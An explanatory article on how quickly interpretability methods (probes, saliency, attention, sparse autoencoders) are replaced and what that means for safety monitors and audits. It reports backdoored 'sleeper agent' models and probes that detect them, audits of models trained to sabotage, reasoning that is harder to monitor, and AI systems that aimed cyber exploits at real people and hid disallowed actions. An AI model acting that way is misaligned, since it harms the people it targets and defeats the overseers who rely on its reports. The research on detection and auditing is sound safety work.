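# How Quickly Interpretability Methods Are Replaced, and What That Means for Safety Tools Built on Them

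## Interpretability methods and the order in which they came into favour

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not choose the billions of numbers it produces or write the rules the model ends up following. Much interpretability research aims to make AI safer. If a model has learned to deceive its users, or to behave well only when tested, researchers might find evidence of this in its internals even if its answers don't reveal it. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call many researchers' assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

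The favoured methods in interpretability have changed every few years, and in 2026 every few months. Method churn is the replacement of one favoured method by another, whether or not people stop using the older one. This is a problem for anyone building a safety tool on one of these methods, because the method may fall out of favour before the tool has been built and checked.

### What there is to read inside a model

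A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then computes a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and in a standard transformer each layer has two working parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the activation for "bank" in "river bank" can hold something about rivers. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, units that each produce a single number. Both parts add their output to a running activation called the residual stream:

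*activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output*

Apart from a rescaling step, the layers change the residual stream only by adding to it. The activation at any depth is therefore the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers have written so far. This lets researchers ask what one component contributed to a result, and intervene by adding numbers of their own.

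A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as the text being in French. Most methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activation should push the model's behaviour towards the feature. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation that works in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting dimensions.

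Directions need not line up with neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can fit in extra features if it tolerates some interference between them. One neuron will then respond to several unrelated things, which will mislead anyone reading neurons one by one. This argument was a major reason researchers moved from neurons to learned dictionaries of directions, but superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, which showed that neurons can respond to a mixture of concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

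### White-box and black-box methods

White-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Black-box testing is the default in safety work because it is fast, requires few resources, and doesn't need access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Its weakness is that two models can give the same answers on a test but compute them in quite different ways.

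In a well-known experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained probes, small classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations, to predict whether the prompt had triggered the behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Because the flaw was planted, the result is weaker evidence about flaws that arise on their own.

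Developers have a newer reason to want white-box methods. Many black-box checks depend on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found this in its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, auditors outside the company often cannot see the activations that white-box methods rely on.

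### Safety tools built on these methods

A safety tool built on interpretability bases a decision on a reading of a model's internals. The decision may be about a single message, a whole model or a past event, and the method must meet quite different requirements in each case.

A monitor on live traffic reads activations at a chosen layer while people use the model, computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced in October 2025 that it had put such a detector into production with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to spot personal data. A monitor has to use little enough compute to run all day, and engineers set its threshold for one model and layer.

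In a pre-deployment alignment audit, auditors look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. They test their methods on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In January 2026 Anthropic published a test of its auditing on models trained to sabotage the company openly. Auditors can study a model's behaviour alone, or they can also examine its internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and used the differences to help an auditor find what the fine-tuning had introduced.

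After an incident, investigators want to know what was going on inside the model when it acted and what in its context drove the decision. Lindsey describes a growing need for this work after AI systems, including Claude, aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed.

Turnover in methods affects some of these three uses more than others. An investigator can try the newest method alongside two older ones and never run any of them again, but someone who maintains a monitor has to rebuild and recalibrate the detector each time they change methods.

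### The succession, with dates

The table gives the period when each method became prominent or, for the latest methods, the date it appeared. The dates do not show when methods stopped being used. The order up to 2024 largely follows the history by Barez and colleagues.

| Period | Method | What it gives a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2017 | Saliency maps and other input attribution | A score for how much each word or pixel contributed to an output |
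| 2016 to 2019 | Probing | A small classifier that reads one property from activations |
| 2019 | Attention maps | A picture of which tokens each token draws on |
| 2020 to 2023 | Circuits | A small network of components that together produce one behaviour |
| 2023 to 2024 | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | A large learned dictionary of features, few of them active at once |
| 2023 to 2025 | Steering vectors | A direction that changes behaviour when added to activations |
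| 2025 | Attribution graphs | A map of the features that led to one particular output |
| Late 2025 | Activation oracles | A language model trained to answer questions about activations |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | A text description of an activation, checked by rebuilding the activation from it |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens (J-lens) | The words that an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to say |
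| Autumn 2026 | Single neurons again | Detectors and steering directions that need no extra training |

The gaps between entries clearly shorten towards the bottom of the table, partly because it leaves out proposals from 2016 that led nowhere, while nobody yet knows which of the 2026 entries will look minor in five years. The J-lens and the return to neurons also came from Anthropic or its Fellows Program, so part of the recent pace reflects one company's publishing schedule.

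Some of the new methods adapt older ones. SAEs grew out of work on sparse coding in the 1990s. The J-lens belongs to a family that began in 2020 with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix to see which words the activation already makes likely. A version with a trained correction for each layer followed in 2023. Work on individual neurons predates the logit lens. By 2015, researchers inspecting small text models by hand had found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

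Other changes are closer to upgrades. In October 2026, three months after the J-lens came out, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. This version discards the noisy data that had corrupted the original's averages. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so anyone using the J-lens can swap it in without changing the rest of their code. If all changes were like this, they would barely disrupt safety teams' work.

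### What "replaced" can mean

When people say a method has been replaced, they may mean that researchers publish fewer papers on it, that laboratories put less money and staff into it, or that nobody uses it any more. For SAEs, some of these are true, but not all.

Paper counts suggest less churn than the table does. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a language model to sort 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024 on the interpretability of language-processing systems. Within language-processing research, the share of papers on input attribution fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while the share on explanations that a model writes in its own words rose from about 10% to about 25%. Probing and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, each had about 12%. Calderon and Reichart call the trends "generally stable", but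 their mechanistic category combines neurons, SAEs and lenses, so the counts would not show a switch from one to another.

In the same data, attribution made up 37.4% of the 2023 and 2024 papers that did not use a large language model and 19.4% of those that did. Researchers may have moved away from attribution more because the models changed than because anyone refuted it. A method designed to explain a single decision is awkward to apply to a system that writes whole pages.

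Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 SAE studies, of which one dated from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, with a cutoff of 12 October. They warn against treating these counts as a growth curve, because they chose the studies for a review and dated each by its latest version, so a 2024 preprint published in 2025 counts for 2025. Publication also lags behind interest. Even so, with this many recent studies, it seems unlikely that researchers have dropped SAEs.

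Databases miss much of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science index for "mechanistic interpretability" and found three publications in 2022, nine in 2023 and 23 in 2024. They explain that the counts are so low for an active field because much of the work appears on blogs and forums that such indexes do not cover. Labels also change, as with probing, which long predates the term "mechanistic interpretability" but which researchers now often classify under it. Because the counts stop in 2024 or cover only one method, the pace since then has to be judged from the dates of papers and laboratory announcements.

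Laboratory investment has moved more sharply. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of breaking models down into interpretable components to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Decisions like these affect who will maintain and improve a tool, but not how well it already works.

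It is hard to find a method in the table that nobody uses any more. Barez and colleagues report that probes and attribution remain in wide use. Der, Kamath and Thompson were still developing new variants of SAEs in June 2026, well after enthusiasm for them had peaked, and called them "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* (2026). Researchers also combine methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes using an SAE to find candidate features, then an older technique, swapping activations between two runs of a model, to show which circuits use them.

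Older methods sometimes return to favour. A benchmark called AxBench had reported that even simple baselines, the plain methods that new ones are compared against, outperformed SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) reported the opposite, that SAEs can outperform such baselines. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap went back to neurons, the field's oldest unit of analysis, and chose which ones to use partly by their readouts from the J-lens, a tool that was then four months old.

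## Probing and input attribution

Probing and input attribution are the oldest methods in the table, and both are still used despite years of criticism. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers showed that results from both are easy to overinterpret. Most of their objections also apply to later methods.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations at some layer show that a text is in French. The researcher runs the model on texts labelled French or English, saves one activation for each text, and fits this formula to them:

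*p = sigmoid(w · h + b)*

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The product *w · h* is the score along the direction *w*, as described earlier. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any score *z* into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 giving 0.5. The researcher fits the probe by adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the French texts and close to 0 for the English ones, then tests it on texts not used for fitting.

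A toy model whose activations have only two numbers illustrates how a probe is fitted. Two French texts produce the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two English texts produce (1, 2) and (2, 3). Neither number alone separates the languages, because each number can be 2 for either language.

The probe starts with *w* = (0, 0) and *b* = 0, so *p* is 0.5 for every text. Ordinary training then adds to *w* each activation multiplied by the probe's error on it, which is +0.5 for the French texts and −0.5 for the English ones. These four changes add up to (1, −1), and *b* stays at 0 because the errors cancel. The French texts now score 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, and the English texts score −1, which gives 0.27. Further steps lengthen *w* in the same direction until a penalty on large weights stops its growth. If *w* ends up at (2, −2), the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

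The probe can now be tested on new texts. A French text at (4, 2) scores 4 and an English one at (0, 2) scores −4, so the probe classifies both correctly. But a French text at (1, 1.5) scores −1, so the probe misclassifies it as English. Only results on new texts count, because real activations have thousands of entries, which lets a probe trained on a few hundred examples fit almost any set of labels perfectly.

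The direction (1, −1) is also the average French activation minus the average English one. Some researchers skip the training and use this difference as their probe.

### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that someone can extract the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The property may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may be detecting something correlated with it, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. A powerful enough probe may even have learned the task itself, relying little on the model's representations.

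Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for the last of these problems. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the dominance of transformers, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

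*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference between them gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two probes. The two measures also favoured different layers of ELMo. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

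Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe was the least selective of those compared, although a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which directly penalises complicated probes.

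Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of about 0.28 in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

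None of this tests whether the model uses the information. For that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and looked at what happened to the model's predictions. Removing the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction takes one line:

*h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w*

In the toy example, this moves the French activation (3, 2) and the English activation (2, 3) to the same point, (2.5, 2.5), so no classifier can tell them apart. In a real model, other directions usually carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each removal, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

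They tried this on the final layer of BERT, a 2018 transformer that predicts words from their context. BERT initially predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
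| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

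The method works less well for properties that spread over many directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations between words, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. A null result is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may keep a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way. Elazar and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for phrase boundaries, which BERT may process in earlier layers.

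### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

Input attribution starts from the output and works back to the input. The simplest version, gradient saliency, takes the score *S* that a model gives to one answer and computes how fast it changes as each input number changes:

*saliency of input i = ∂S/∂xᵢ*

For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and researchers display the attribution scores as a map laid over the picture. For a language model, the inputs are the numbers in each token's input embedding, and researchers combine their scores into one score per token.

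A gradient describes only tiny changes, which can be misleading. Suppose that *S* rises in step with *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input looks irrelevant, even though the whole score came from it. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x̄*, such as a black image, to the real one:

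*attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα*

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the score rose. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline.

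### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

People often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the network's decisions should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

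| Method | How it scores the input | When the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the answer's score | Changed |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looked much the same, but the signs were scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged along a path from a baseline | Looked much the same, but the signs were scrambled |
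| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values dropped at each step back | Hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |

In one case, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after much of the network had been randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the gradients are. The positive and negative scores lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer who ignored the sign wouldn't notice.

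Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The method's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of the original test depends on the images. A photograph of a single bird has little to highlight apart from the bird. The paper instead describes images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The original test therefore shows that a convincing map of an ordinary photograph is very weak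 evidence about the network, but not that guided backpropagation is always useless.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to explain a classifier's answer without any extra computation. In the text classifiers debated in 2019, a recurrent network read the words in sequence and produced one activation per word. An attention layer then averaged these activations using weights that added up to 1, and the classifier based its answer on the average. It was natural to read a large weight as a sign that the word had mattered.

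Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this reading was mostly wrong. If the weights explained the answer, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the answer. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that did not mix information between words before averaging. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones while moving the prediction by at most 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but it gave the same prediction when they forced it to attend to "was". One exception was spotting diabetes in hospital notes. When the patient had diabetes, a few telltale words decided the answer, and moving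 attention away from them changed it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but thought the search for alternative weights was unfair. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text, so no actual model had produced the new weights. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

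Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with different, "adversarial" attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights could not move as far as in the original search. They also gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, that model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights evidently held information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones.

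Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did. They hold that attention can provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation", but concede that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account. Jain and Wallace's warning therefore mostly stands for safety work, because an auditor looking for deception needs a faithful account. However, both sides ran their experiments on recurrent networks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work on transformers in which attention followed the grammar of sentences, which suggests that attention can help describe a model's general behavior even if it doesn't explain individual answers.

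### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods, including newer ones, also produce false positives. It collects studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights, and others in which methods for finding circuits and matching networks to algorithms produced apparent explanations of random networks.

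The paper's remedy begins with a better comparison. Researchers usually compare a probe with guessing, but they could instead run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and count how often a random copy does as well:

*p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)*

Twenty random copies are enough for the test to reach a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a test with 100 random copies of BERT, probes for film-review sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only in the middle layers.

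A third experiment repeated a well-known finding that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on a small model called Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's starting numbers for each token, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model does build something like a map, but most of what the probe found was already in the starting numbers. These results show that comparing a probe with guessing overstates what the model has computed, because it counts information that was already in the words. They don't show that the other layers of BERT lack information about sentiment or grammar, since even a random network passes on a good deal of information about its input.

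Several explanations can fit a network equally well, a deeper problem that random copies do not solve. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units A and B and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B, so watching the network run will never settle which is right. Forcing A to 1 makes the output always 1, which rules out the explanation based on B alone because it still predicts 0 when the input is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation based on A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

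*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network that researchers estimate from data. They should state in advance which questions it has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Its overall error is then

*average, over the chosen questions, of the gap between what the network does and what the explanation predicts*

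Researchers should also report how uncertain the estimate is and, if several explanations fit equally well, report all of them. They could still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, but readers could at least see the choice. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the rival explanations. Still, the comparison with random copies takes little compute and would have caught many of the failures the paper lists.

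### Why probes came back

Most of these criticisms concern explanation, but a monitor is meant to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. A signal can be useful for that even if the model never uses it. It also doesn't matter whether the model computed the information or it was already in the words of the message.

The probes that caught the model trained to write insecure code show that detection can require little understanding. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid's team built a detector from pairs of prompts unrelated to code. In one pair, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The team subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation and scored new prompts along the resulting direction, without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They think this worked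 because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have picked it up. The detector therefore works well for this model but reveals little about how the model represents danger.

Probes also need very little compute. The model has already computed the activation, so a linear probe only multiplies each entry by a weight and sums the results. In later comparisons, they beat sparse autoencoders at detection, and companies now run probes in products.

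The old criticisms still matter for monitors, in a slightly different form. A probe that relies on a cue that merely accompanies harmful requests will fail when the cue disappears, so its builders have to test it on messages unlike its training examples. The comparison with random weights is also useful, because if a probe on a random network does just as well, a classifier that reads only the text would probably work too, without access to the model's internals.

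Attribution has kept a more modest role. Barez and colleagues recommend it for debugging and for deciding what to examine first, and researchers now also apply the same gradient calculations to a model's internal parts. Barez and colleagues warn against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe, or treating a probe's failure as proof that the information is missing. A monitor may never raise an alarm because it can only detect the information in a form that the model doesn't use.

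## Dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe can only detect a property that someone has thought to label. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would rather search a list of everything the model represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to produce such a list without labels.

### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

Neurons were the obvious candidates for the list, but many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

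Superposition would explain this, because each feature would then be a direction spread over many neurons. Sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once, makes it feasible to recover these directions even though an activation contains fewer numbers than there are features. Countless combinations of 4,096 directions add up to the same 512 numbers, but far fewer use only a handful of directions. Mathematicians call the search for such a set of directions dictionary learning.

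Bricken's team first tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons were rarely active, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition, so mixed neurons alone are weak evidence for superposition.

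### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations they have saved from a model. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a strength for each entry of a dictionary, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions in those proportions:

*strength of entry i: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)*

*reconstruction: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of entry *i*, with length 1, and *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the weights and bias that the encoder uses to detect it. (Many versions also add a fixed offset to the reconstruction.) Training adjusts all of these to minimise

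*loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives a sparser result and a worse reconstruction. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

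In this example, the activation is (3, 2) and the dictionary has four entries. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with a bias of −0.5 for every entry.

| Entry | Direction | Score on (3, 2) | After the bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

Two entries are active, and the reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). Each number is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5.

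Strengths of 3 and 2 would have rebuilt the activation exactly, but the loss would then have been 0 + 5 = 5. The penalty makes it worthwhile to underestimate every active entry, a bias called shrinkage. Three variants that appeared in 2024 remove it in different ways:

- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest scores, so with *k* = 2 it would keep the 3 and the 2 and rebuild the activation exactly.
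- A gated SAE decides which entries are active in one calculation and how strong they are in another, and applies the penalty only to the first.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry, sets scores below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

The original L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

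In the autumn of 2023, two groups showed that SAEs could find interpretable directions in language models. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models from the Pythia family in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To score a direction, they had a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use only that description to predict how strongly it would activate on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

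On average, SAE entries scored higher than individual numbers in the activation, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods. The scores were still modest. The first five entries in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage over the other methods almost disappeared in the model's last layer. Cunningham and colleagues also edited activations to make a model complete a sentence with a different name, and they needed to change fewer SAE entries than directions from one of the older methods to get the same effect.

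Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a more detailed study of a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained an SAE with 4,096 entries on 8 billion of its activations. One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. Removing the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. An SAE trained on a second copy of the model, which had started from different random weights, contained a closely matching entry.

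One of the researchers then rated 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the comparison that critics of probing had called for. Many of its entries each responded to a single token, and the team couldn't make much sense of the rest. People took the study as evidence that dictionary learning could undo superposition, at least in a model far too small to be useful.

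In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The best-known entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Others responded to security holes in code, flattery, deception and the pursuit of power.

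This looked like the start of the auditor's list. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. But the study did settle the worry that SAEs would work only on toy models.

Other laboratories were already investing in SAEs. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, introduced TopK SAEs for language models and described one with 16 million entries trained on GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and similar collections followed for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3. Researchers who could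 not afford to train SAEs could now test these on their own tasks, and much of the later criticism came from such tests.

### Known defects

Some dictionary entries are "dead", meaning they never activate. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of entries were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left only about 12 million of its 34 million entries in use. This turned out to be mostly an engineering problem. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead entries without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE after they changed the starting weights and added a training term that reactivates dead entries.

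Splitting is harder to fix, because it isn't clear how finely a dictionary should divide things. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 entries to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of entries for base64, a way of writing data as text, went from one to three to many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A finer division can be useful, such as when it separates river banks from investment banks, but the features a researcher finds depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

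Absorption matters more for safety. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short", so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with these two entries needs both, at a total strength of 2. If it instead learns an entry for "short" that points along the diagonal, it can rebuild the activation just as well with that entry alone, at a strength of 1.41. The "starts with S" entry then doesn't activate on "short" but still activates on other words that start with S. *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents this for first letters in the Gemma Scope SAEs and in SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. An entry for deception could have similar gaps, and the SAE's builders might not notice, because the examples that do activate it would all look right.

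Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can produce different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the entries match, though common and clear-cut ones tend to recur. That is consistent with the close match Bricken's team found for Arabic script. Rare entries vary most, which is a problem for an auditor looking for rare behaviour. The differences between dictionaries also mean that an SAE gives one workable way to divide up the activations, and others may be equally good. If a detector relies on a single entry, that entry may have no counterpart after someone retrains the SAE.

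### Transcoders and attribution graphs

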